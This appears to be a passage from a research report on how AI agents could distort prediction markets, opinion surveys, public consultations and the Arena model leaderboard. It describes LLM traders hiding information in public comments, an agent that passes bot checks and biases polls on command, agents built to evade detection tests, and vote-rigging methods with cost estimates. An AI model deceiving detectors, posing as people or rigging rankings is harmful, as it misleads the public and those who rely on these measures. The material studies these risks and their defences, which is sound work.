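In the hardest version, agents had to learn from a price that did not change. Each agent saw the other two agents' clues but not its own, and the answer was "yes" only if exactly two of the three clues were positive. All three were positive. The first agent saw two positive clues but could not tell whether its own was positive, so the right price was 50%. From that price, the others could infer that the second and third agents' clues were not both negative. If the third agent's clue had been negative, the second agent would have known the answer and moved the price to 0% or 100%. A rational second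 agent would instead leave the price at 50%, so the third agent could work out that its own clue was positive and the answer was "no".

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, many of them small or already old. In the two easier versions, the median market gave the right answer a probability of nearly 100%. This fell to 73% in the third version and to 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. More than 19% of markets in the hardest version gave the right answer almost no chance.

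In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models. They did better in the three easier versions but failed about as often in the hardest. When they failed, they did less harm because they tended to leave the price near 50% instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. Stronger models have come out since, so this limit may not last.

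Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, and others to maximise it over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect what others believed. This made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final price. However, the experiment did not test manipulation, because none of the agents had anything to gain outside the market, unlike a company that would profit from a regulator's reaction to a false price.

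The agents held information back. Galanis compared their public comments with their private reasoning, and in 99% of the markets compared, the comments were on average much shorter and revealed less. Agents became more truthful in rounds three, six and nine, as if the market were about to close, even when several rounds remained. Galanis concludes that they were not carrying out a plan across rounds.

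Galanis also started the markets at different prices, which is the closest the experiment came to manipulation. On average, the starting price had no detectable effect on the final price. Rasooly and Rozzi's bets on Manifold did have lasting effects, but Galanis's agents together had enough information to settle the question. Traders forecasting the risk of an AI accident in 2035 don't have that kind of information.

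### Warnings about AI swarms

In January 2026 *Science* published a warning by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's responses. Such swarms could make it look as if many independent people agreed. The article was mainly a projection from what AI models and earlier influence campaigns could already do, and did not document a fully developed swarm in operation.

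No swarm is known to have moved a public crowd forecast. The bots observed on forecasting platforms have been declared ones, which forecast nearly as well as professionals and often use similar models. Galanis's agents concealed information, but they traded in groups of three, each for itself rather than towards a shared goal. Their poor planning is also weak evidence of how well a swarm would plan, since an operator could write the plan.

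A few fake accounts can distort a small crowd forecast, although the warnings emphasise scale. One person with 13 email addresses could outweigh 100 older forecasts on Metaculus in an afternoon, though a sudden group of new accounts with no history would be easy to notice. AI agents could build up months of good forecasts for those accounts, write different arguments for each, and renew their forecasts at different times to keep their weight high.

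## AI respondents in surveys and public consultations

Most surveys give a new respondent full weight from the first answer, whereas a fake forecaster may need months of good forecasts before anyone takes it seriously. Surveys' main protection is therefore control over who can take part.

### Who can get into the sample

Anyone who finds an open survey link can respond. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey on foot care in Western Australia that was shared this way. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. Most of the responses looked AI-generated, judging by their wording, implausible personal details and short completion times, though some came from local internet addresses and gave correct postcodes.

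The researchers had offered an A$20 voucher for completing three rounds, which was probably the motive. If so, this attack on a live survey was fraud rather than manipulation, because the senders didn't care about the result. Nobody has established whether AI agents filled in the forms or a simple script submitted text that a model had written.

Many of the polls quoted in debates about AI regulation come from opt-in online panels, such as YouGov's, whose members sign themselves up and earn a small reward for each survey. Panels vary a great deal in their exposure to AI respondents, because some check their members' identities and track them for years, while others pass on respondents from several outside suppliers.

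For a probability sample, the pollster picks addresses or phone numbers at random and contacts the people there. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its American panel this way and often polls it about AI, says that AI-faked responses threaten opt-in surveys but not its own. Pew has a reputation to protect, but its reasoning is sound, because someone who invents 1,000 people can't make Pew contact them.

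The best-known surveys of experts on AI risk are also hard for outsiders to enter. For its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them answered. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of a few hundred invited experts. If each invitation works only once, an outsider would have to take over an expert's email account or convince the organisers that an invented expert was real.

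The greater worry with these surveys is that the experts who reply may not represent those invited. Only about 15% of the experts AI Impacts contacted replied. If researchers who worry about AI were more willing to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's concern even without fake responses. An invited expert could also let an AI model fill in the answers, and the survey would then partly measure the model's output instead of expert opinion on AI risk.

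### An agent that answers like a person

The strongest demonstration that AI agents can pass as survey respondents is *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that answered as an invented person with an age, income, home state and political party, and that remembered its earlier answers. The agent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with a single set of general instructions of about 500 words.

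Westwood tested the agent as 300 of these invented people, each answering 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

The 99.8% figure comes from a simulation. To save time, Westwood collected the answers directly from the model instead of having the agent fill in 300 web surveys. He separately showed that the agent could complete a survey on Qualtrics, a popular survey site. The figure therefore measures how convincing the answers were, and provides little evidence of how likely an agent is to join a real panel and stay on it.

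He also tested whether the agent would bias a poll on command. Without special instructions, 38.3% of the invented people preferred a Republican for president in 2028. This rose to 97.3% when he told the agent to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when he told it to favour Democrats. The party membership the agent reported hardly changed, so weighting the sample by party would not have corrected the bias.

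### How many fake responses change the result

In a close poll, a few fake responses are enough. Suppose *n* honest people choose between two options, and a share *p* of them choose the less popular one. A manipulator adds *k* fake responses for that option until it reaches half of the total:

*(np + k) ÷ (n + k) = 1/2*

Multiplying out gives 2np + 2k = n + k, so

*k = n(1 − 2p)*

Suppose 48% of 1,500 honest respondents are on the losing side. Adding 60 fake respondents to that side produces a tie, and one more reverses the result. The number needed for a tie is the leader's margin (1 − 2p, where p is the losing side's share) multiplied by the number of honest respondents. The table compares a typical opinion poll with a survey of 300 experts.

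| Share choosing the less popular option | Fakes needed among 300 experts | Fakes needed in a poll of 1,500 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 48% | 12 | 60 |
| 45% | 30 | 150 |
| 40% | 60 | 300 |
| 30% | 120 | 600 |

Westwood made a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader's advantage outside the margin of error.

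A manipulator may only need to shift a result, not reverse it. Raising a share from *p* to *q* in a poll with *n* genuine responses takes *n*(*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*) fake ones. Lifting support for a pause in AI development from 30% to 35% in a poll with 1,500 genuine responses would take about 115 fakes. These formulas treat every response equally, so the true number depends on how the pollster weights the sample.

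Westwood put the cost of a fake response at about five cents, while a typical survey paid $1.50. At those prices, the 60 fakes would cost $3 and earn $90, so the panel's payments would more than cover the cost of manipulating it.

The hard part would be getting fake respondents into the sample. If a pollster draws respondents at random from a panel with 100,000 honest members, a manipulator would need about 4,000 fake accounts to expect 60 fake responses alongside 1,500 honest ones. Westwood acknowledges that a manipulator would need both to have the accounts and to be lucky enough to have them selected, and he considers samples drawn from postal addresses probably immune.

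### How common AI respondents are

Critics of Westwood's study focus on the difference between answering a survey and getting into one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a panel without human help. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent could complete a survey from a link. To stay on a good panel, an agent would also need a believable history and a way to evade monitoring that compares accounts across many surveys.

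PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected this letter in May 2026. One of the letter's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for the survey company Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise the company. Even so, their main point is right. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is weaker, because he released the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into surveys.

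Prolific also paid for a study of live surveys, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, with Gordon as lead author. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely to come from AI. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The study's abstract describes the data as thirteen samples from ten platforms. The flagged answers were often careless and inconsistent, while AI chatbots that the team tested did better than people on nearly every measure, so simple scripts probably produced most of the flagged answers.

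These low figures depend on Prolific's detector. In a trial, it correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. A detector that missed 2% of AI-completed surveys would still have an 8% chance of catching all 125, and those surveys came from only five different agents. Westwood declined to join the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and had not let outside researchers examine the detector. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run his agent against the detector.

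Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, who all work at universities, published more independent evidence in October 2026 in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people they watched complete the survey in person, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

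| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---:|---:|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

People at home who looked up an answer or pasted in text could also fail, so these rates are not counts of AI agents. This may also be why the rates are higher than in the Prolific-funded study. Prolific's rate did not differ statistically significantly from that of the people tested in person. Both studies found by far the worst results on MTurk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

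The suspected AI responses also changed the survey's results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who had failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who had passed. The average among MTurk respondents was far higher than among people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspected responses. This matters for public polls about AI, because people who hand their surveys to an AI agent probably have unusual views on the subject.

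### Why a fraudster's losses may not deter a manipulator

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the tests were. A seventh designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey. That designer's agent was never caught, although the designer did not try to get past one of the five tests. The agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, which paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight minutes for people.

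The researchers conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to be profitable. That should discourage fraudsters, but a manipulator's aim is to change the survey's result. Submitting sixty responses would lose about $314, a trivial sum for a campaign that wants to change a national headline. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) adds that AI agents have been getting cheaper quickly, so even the protection against fraudsters may not last.

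A small, targeted attack would also be hard to detect from figures like those in the table. Sixty fake responses in a sample of 1,560 would be 3.8%, not far above the 2.4% of real people who failed the tests in person. No published case shows AI agents reversing the result of a real opinion poll, but the studies that estimate how common AI respondents are weren't designed to find one.

Most survey fraud probably still comes from people. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied suspicious MTurk accounts between 2018 and 2023. They showed the account holders pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the team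 then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found people buying and selling survey accounts on Facebook.

Although Litman has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, seeing the respondents on video is good evidence. However, it dates from 2023, when capable AI agents barely existed. Westwood agrees that people rushing through surveys for money are probably still the most common problem. The trade in accounts could also help AI agents, because an operator could buy an account that a real person had already verified.

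Honest respondents use AI as well. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used it to answer open-ended survey questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a more recent Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with such a question, though some may not have been using AI. Such use can make people's answers more alike, as it can with forecasts, even though the respondents are real.

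### Checks that suit surveys

Panels can make fake accounts harder to create by checking members' identities. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show government identification and take a matching selfie. Verasight requires an American mobile number and compares members' details with public records such as the voter file. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and an identity check at sign-up does not prove that the same person answers later surveys.

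Questions meant to detect AI respondents need to be tested on people first. Some of the 12 tests that Zhang and colleagues tried wrongly flagged more than 16% of the real people, so a researcher relying on those tests would have reported many AI respondents where there were none. The team recommends changing the tests often, because their most evasive agent succeeded only when it knew the tests in advance. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that this conflicts with the scientific practice of publishing methods so that others can repeat them.

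Stricter checks also drive away some of the people a survey needs, so a poll could become less representative as it becomes harder to fake. Difficult puzzles screen out respondents with less education or weaker English, and identification requirements deter undocumented workers and political minorities.

Someone who receives a poll result can ask the pollster how it recruited respondents, how often the panel rechecks identities, and how many surveys a member may take in a day. The flip formula gives a rough idea of how much the pollster's answers matter. In an opt-in poll of 1,500, 31 undetected fakes could overturn a two-point lead, but 100 could leave a 30-point lead in place. For an expert survey, the easiest protection is a personal link for each participant, which Gurr and colleagues introduced after their first round.

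### Comments that nobody sent

Public consultations are easier to flood than surveys, because agencies usually accept comments from anyone. In 2017 the American communications regulator consulted on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. A student who opposed the repeal had used simple software to send 7.7 million under invented names. The regulator repealed the rules, as it had already proposed to do, so the fakes probably made little difference.

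In principle, the number of comments shouldn't matter. Stuart Shapiro, a former official in the White House office that reviews regulations, said in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that consultations are "not a plebiscite" and that no administration would let the totals affect its decision. He is probably right about federal agencies, but elected members of a local board may see a large number of comments as a warning from voters.

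In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against fees on new gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy software. Its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten. Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many local governments opposed the fees, so nobody can say whether the fees would have passed without the comments.

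It is also unclear how many of the comments were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and received five replies. Two people confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of comments sent without the person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the headline about AI-generated comments, but the three denials are troubling whether or not AI wrote the comments.

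A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a software company that uses AI sent the regional air regulator at least 85 letters against a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the letters. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never written to the regulator. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that staff had taken note of local opposition, so the letters may have helped bring about that recommendation. No public evidence shows how much of the text an AI model produced, or that an AI agent ran the campaign.

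Fake comments can also accompany real opposition. In March 2026 Ohio regulators refused a permit for a large solar farm after receiving dozens of comments with apparently false names or addresses, though no evidence links those comments to AI. Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, reports that the regulators acknowledged the problem but found substantial opposition even without those comments, including from local governments.

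The few counts available suggest that AI-written comments are not yet common everywhere. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two recent Federal Communications Commission consultations through an AI detector, which classified 91% as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. But most of the 144 comments came from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, and neither consultation had attracted a mass campaign.

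Consultations on AI regulation attract many short comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) set aside 10,452 comments of less than two pages from American federal consultations, at least 2,024 of which were form letters. Form letters are legitimate if the people who sign them agree with them, and officials can easily group identical ones. But an AI model can word each letter differently, so one organised campaign may look like thousands of separate opinions.

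Officials can't solve the problem of fake comments by rejecting all AI-written text. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) points out that AI could help ordinary people understand complicated proposals and write useful comments, although well-resourced groups may benefit more. A letter drafted by a model still expresses a resident's real opinion if the resident asked the model to explain the rule and then signed the letter, but a letter sent in the resident's name without their permission doesn't, even if a person wrote it.

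Verifying who sent a comment therefore matters more than detecting AI. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure portal for comments, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have federal agencies label mass comments and set policies for computer-generated ones. An agency can also read comments for facts and arguments it had missed, since repeating an argument 20,000 times doesn't make it stronger. If the agency needs to know how many residents oppose a rule, it can commission a probability survey.

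## False votes on model leaderboards

An agency can read public comments for their arguments and ignore how many there are, but Arena can't ignore vote counts as easily because its main rankings of AI models summarize users' votes. Companies quote those rankings in their marketing, and people bet on them. Three research teams have shown in simulations with stored copies of Arena's data that false votes could change the order. None of them cast false votes on the live site, and the best-known account of a live attack is the Reddit user's unverified claim.

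### From votes to scores

In Arena's blind contests, users pick the better of two answers or call a tie. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models usually have an equal chance of selection, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking.

Arena then gives each model a score using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

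*Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))*

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

Suppose voters preferred model A to model C in 60 of 100 contests and model B to model C in 61 of 100, and no contest has paired A with B. If C's score is fixed at 1,000, the formula gives A 1,070 and B 1,078, so B ranks first. If somebody then adds two votes for C over B, B has 61 wins in 102 contests and its score falls to 1,069. A now ranks first, although nobody has cast a new vote on A.

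On the real leaderboard, millions of votes connect the models, so two votes would usually have a tiny effect. But each model's score still depends on its opponents' scores, which depend on the scores of their own opponents.

Arena adjusts the formula when it notices a systematic bias. In May 2026 it began counting votes from contests that it had inserted into ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Users in those contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Such terms can correct a bias that many voters share, but not the votes of a few people who deliberately favour one model.

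### The price of first place

Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because an attacker can often tell which model wrote a response. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack on about 1.67 million stored votes, assuming that the attacker could identify models with 95% accuracy. The attacker voted for a chosen model whenever it seemed to appear and abstained otherwise.

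| Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Each prompt the attacker submits counts as an interaction, whether or not a vote follows. The attacker needs so many interactions because the simulation included about 130 models, and each appeared in only about one contest in 65. Demoting a model is no harder than promoting one. Pushing the leader down to second place took 557 votes. A competitor, or someone who had bet against the leader, might want to do this.

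Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as follows:

*Total cost = accounts × price per account + actions × cost per action + cost of attributing responses*

The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the maximum per account, rounded up. If the site sets no limit, one account is enough, and each action costs almost nothing. The total cost is then about $440, which pays for collecting enough sample responses to tell the models apart.

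The table below adds two defences. It assumes that Arena allows 100 interactions per account and that an account costs $2. Both figures are invented. The last column also assumes that Arena ignores any prompt it has seen before, so the attacker pays to prepare a new prompt each time instead of making a single payment of $440. Huang and colleagues estimate that each new prompt costs about $2.20 to prepare.

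| Change in rank | No limits | 100 interactions per account | Limit plus a new prompt each time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second to first | $440 | $1,340 | $99,900 |
| Fifth to first | $440 | $4,560 | $457,320 |

At these prices, limiting accounts would hardly discourage someone with a large bet on the result. Requiring new prompts looks much more effective, but the $2.20 figure is probably too high. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, could often identify which model had answered a new prompt without preparing for each prompt separately. On the live site, they correctly identified each of three models at least 22 times out of 30. They did not cast any votes there.

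A simple script could carry out the attacks in these simulations. An AI agent would mainly help by writing a different, natural-sounding prompt for every contest and by varying its behaviour between accounts. That would weaken defences that rely on detecting repetition, but the operator would still have to obtain the accounts.

### What Arena has done about it

Huang and colleagues warned Arena in August 2024, and members of Arena's team joined the study. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes when a response revealed the model's name. After the warning, it began adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block bots. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred, since an attempt could have gone unnoticed.

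In September 2025, Arena started removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings changed only slightly.

Arena has not explained exactly how it identifies anomalous voters. Huang and colleagues tested one method, which calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to make the same series of choices. It flags a user if fewer than 1% of ordinary users would make choices at least as unusual. The method caught attackers who voted randomly in contests without their chosen model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in these contests, because those votes looked normal.

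The researchers' defense was to publish a slightly inaccurate ranking. An attacker who copied it would repeat its errors and be easier to detect. Adding more errors makes detection easier, but it also misleads honest users.

Tests of this kind also need a fair number of votes from each person, but the 477,322 users in the stored data cast an average of only 3.5 votes each. A 1% error rate would also wrongly flag nearly 4,800 of them.

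### Votes on other models

An attacker who votes only when one chosen model appears can't use about 64 of every 65 contests. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who also casts false votes on other models, which can affect the chosen model's rank because the models' scores are linked. They used about 1.7 million stored votes on 129 models and reported that hundreds of false votes could be enough to improve a model's rank.

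Their best-known result is larger but took more votes. A small Microsoft model, Phi-3-small, rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes. Across six models, 20,000 new votes produced an average rise of about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared. (Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, even if the attacker abstains, so these figures are comparable to the interactions in the first table.)

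Even when the chosen model appeared in none of the new contests, the attack raised it five or six places through votes on other models alone. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

Min and colleagues raised models ten places with 20,000 interactions, whereas moving a model from second to first took 45,000 in the simulation by Huang and colleagues. Min and colleagues used a more efficient method, but they also chose models that started at about 92nd place on average. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far false votes could lift a model was the number of rivals less than 50 points above it. A model just below a dense group can pass many rivals with a small gain in score.

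Min and colleagues also tested some defences. Suspending users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, in which the attacker keeps abstaining. A second filter discarded votes against any model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, but the more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places. This filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. A favourite with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten, and deleting those losses would make the gap between the models look larger than it is.

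### Choosing the prompts and adding competitors

Selective prompting means choosing prompts that suit one model, like the Croatian ones described earlier. It does not require false votes or identifying which model wrote each response. Fleisig and colleagues found that as few as 500 added contests could change a model's rank. They could also raise a model by up to 14 places when they grouped prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of language.

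The researchers used just over 100,000 votes on 55 models, and allowed themselves up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, or ten extra copies of a model.

| Method | Largest rise |
|---|---:|
| False votes | 20 places |
| Selective prompting | 15 places |
| Added models | 15 places |
| Added models and selective prompting together | 45 places |

The 45-place rise is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined method. Added models alone lifted the typical model by fewer than three places.

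Adding models to a leaderboard can change the order of those already on it, because a Bradley–Terry ranking roughly follows each model's average chance of beating the others. Suppose A and B are evenly matched. A beats C 80% of the time and D 50% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time and D 75% of the time. Across C and D, A averages 65% and B averages 67.5%, so B ranks higher. Adding two more copies of C raises A's average to 72.5% and lowers B's to about 64%, which puts A ahead.

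Arena's rules make this harder on its own site than in the simulation. Arena lists only foundation models that come from their original developers and are available to the global public. An outsider therefore could not simply submit ten copies of someone else's model, but a large developer could release several similar models of its own.

Ordinary decisions about which models to include can have the same effect as manipulation. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed one influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Of the remaining models, 28 changed position, by up to ten places. An official who sees a model fall in the rankings should therefore check whether Arena has recently retired one of its usual opponents.

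### Whether five million votes are enough

Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as Fleisig and colleagues used. When they varied their dataset from a quarter of its original size to double, the number of false votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion. Rises of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes in their data. If the same proportion holds, similar rises would take up to 100,000 on the text leaderboard, though five million votes is far outside the range they tested. Their results apply more directly to Arena's coding and search leaderboards, which are closer in size to their dataset.

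The total number of votes can also make a leaderboard seem more secure than it is, because a new model's score depends on only a small part of that total. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, 696 votes lifted a model from second to first. That was equal to 0.04% of all votes but 3.5% of the model's own 20,071 votes.

New and leading models may also appear more often than others, since an earlier version of the site's policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned showing them more frequently. If a model appeared in one contest out of ten, an attacker could collect 696 votes on it in about 7,000 interactions instead of 45,000. The newest models often compete for first place, so the top rank, which attracts the most attention and betting, may be easier to manipulate than the size of the leaderboard suggests.

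### When two votes decide the leader

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), by researchers at MIT and IBM, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest group whose removal would change the leader. Removing just two votes, or about 0.003%, put GPT-4-0125-preview ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model.

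In both contests, the user had preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4-0125-preview. The weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Such upsets have an unusually large influence because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win would pull it up.

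This finding concerns two models with almost equal scores, not an attack. The researchers could look at every vote and remove the two that mattered most, while a manipulator on the live site can add votes but can't delete other people's. There is no sign that the two votes were dishonest. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in remarks quoted by The Decoder that users may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

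The same method changed the top team in historical basketball data by removing 17 of 109,892 games. This sensitivity doesn't suggest that anyone fixed those games. The ranking on MT-Bench, a test that uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was less sensitive. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found further evidence that votes can manipulate rankings because models' scores are close. Random changes to the votes barely affected the overall order. Moving a model past its rival by more than the statistical margin of error took, on average, about 13 times as many carefully chosen changes as moving it past by any margin.

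An assessor can estimate that margin from the number of votes. For a model in evenly matched contests against opponents whose scores are already well known, and ignoring ties, the formula gives

*95% margin of error ≈ 681 points ÷ √(number of votes)*

With 1,000 votes, a score is therefore uncertain by about 22 points either way, and with 10,000 by about 7. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 11 points in November 2026, each model would have needed about 7,700 votes to make it unlikely that the gap was due to chance. If two models have fewer votes than this test requires, an official should treat them as tied. But the margin covers only chance, and thousands of false votes would narrow it, making the wrong score look more precise.

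### Private tests and Llama 4

Developers can gain an advantage without false votes, because Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and withdraw models that do badly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck. With 3,000 votes each, the top scorer would look about 13 points better than it was, by the same approximation as above. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena rejected a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

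The site was right that luck alone would not produce a 100-point advantage. But the 11-point advantage it called "minimal" was as large as the gap between first and second place in November 2026, so an advantage that size can still decide who leads.

LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An advantage that comes from luck does fade, but slowly. If a model keeps 3,000 lucky votes and receives 3,000 new ones, about half the advantage remains, and after 27,000 new votes a tenth remains. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after the model's release. Anyone using the ranking for a decision should wait until that label is removed.

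New votes do not remove the advantage of adapting a model to Arena's voters. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the public release. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers users had seen on the leaderboard.

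This required no false votes. The score may have fairly measured how much voters liked the experimental model, but it was a poor guide to the model that people could use. The ranking misled readers regardless of Meta's purpose, but whether to call this manipulation depends on that purpose, which is unclear from the label.

Arena has since tightened its rules for developers that want a score before a model's public launch. They must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference. Developers can still test several variants privately, and can still train a model to please Arena's voters if they release that same model.

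Some developers also get more of the data that would help them do this. Singh and colleagues estimated that the two companies with the most data had received 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on some Arena data improved performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on the real leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the 112% figure, but training on voters' past preferences would very likely help somewhat.

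Both sides had an interest in the outcome of the dispute. Singh's team included employees of Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and the site depends on its reputation for fairness. The site denied favouring large companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But even if every company can submit 27 variants, those with more models to test will benefit most.

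### Defences and their side effects

Fleisig and colleagues suggest making false voting harder by requiring voters to log in and verify their identity. Arena could then look for people whose votes consistently help one model, including votes in contests without that model. They also recommend stopping users from viewing many contests without voting. This limit would expose an attacker who skips contests until one model appears, but it would also inconvenience people who just want to compare answers or have no clear preference.

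As with surveys, verification can make the results less representative. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Verification also wouldn't stop a company from asking a few hundred employees to vote for its model, especially if they voted normally most of the time.

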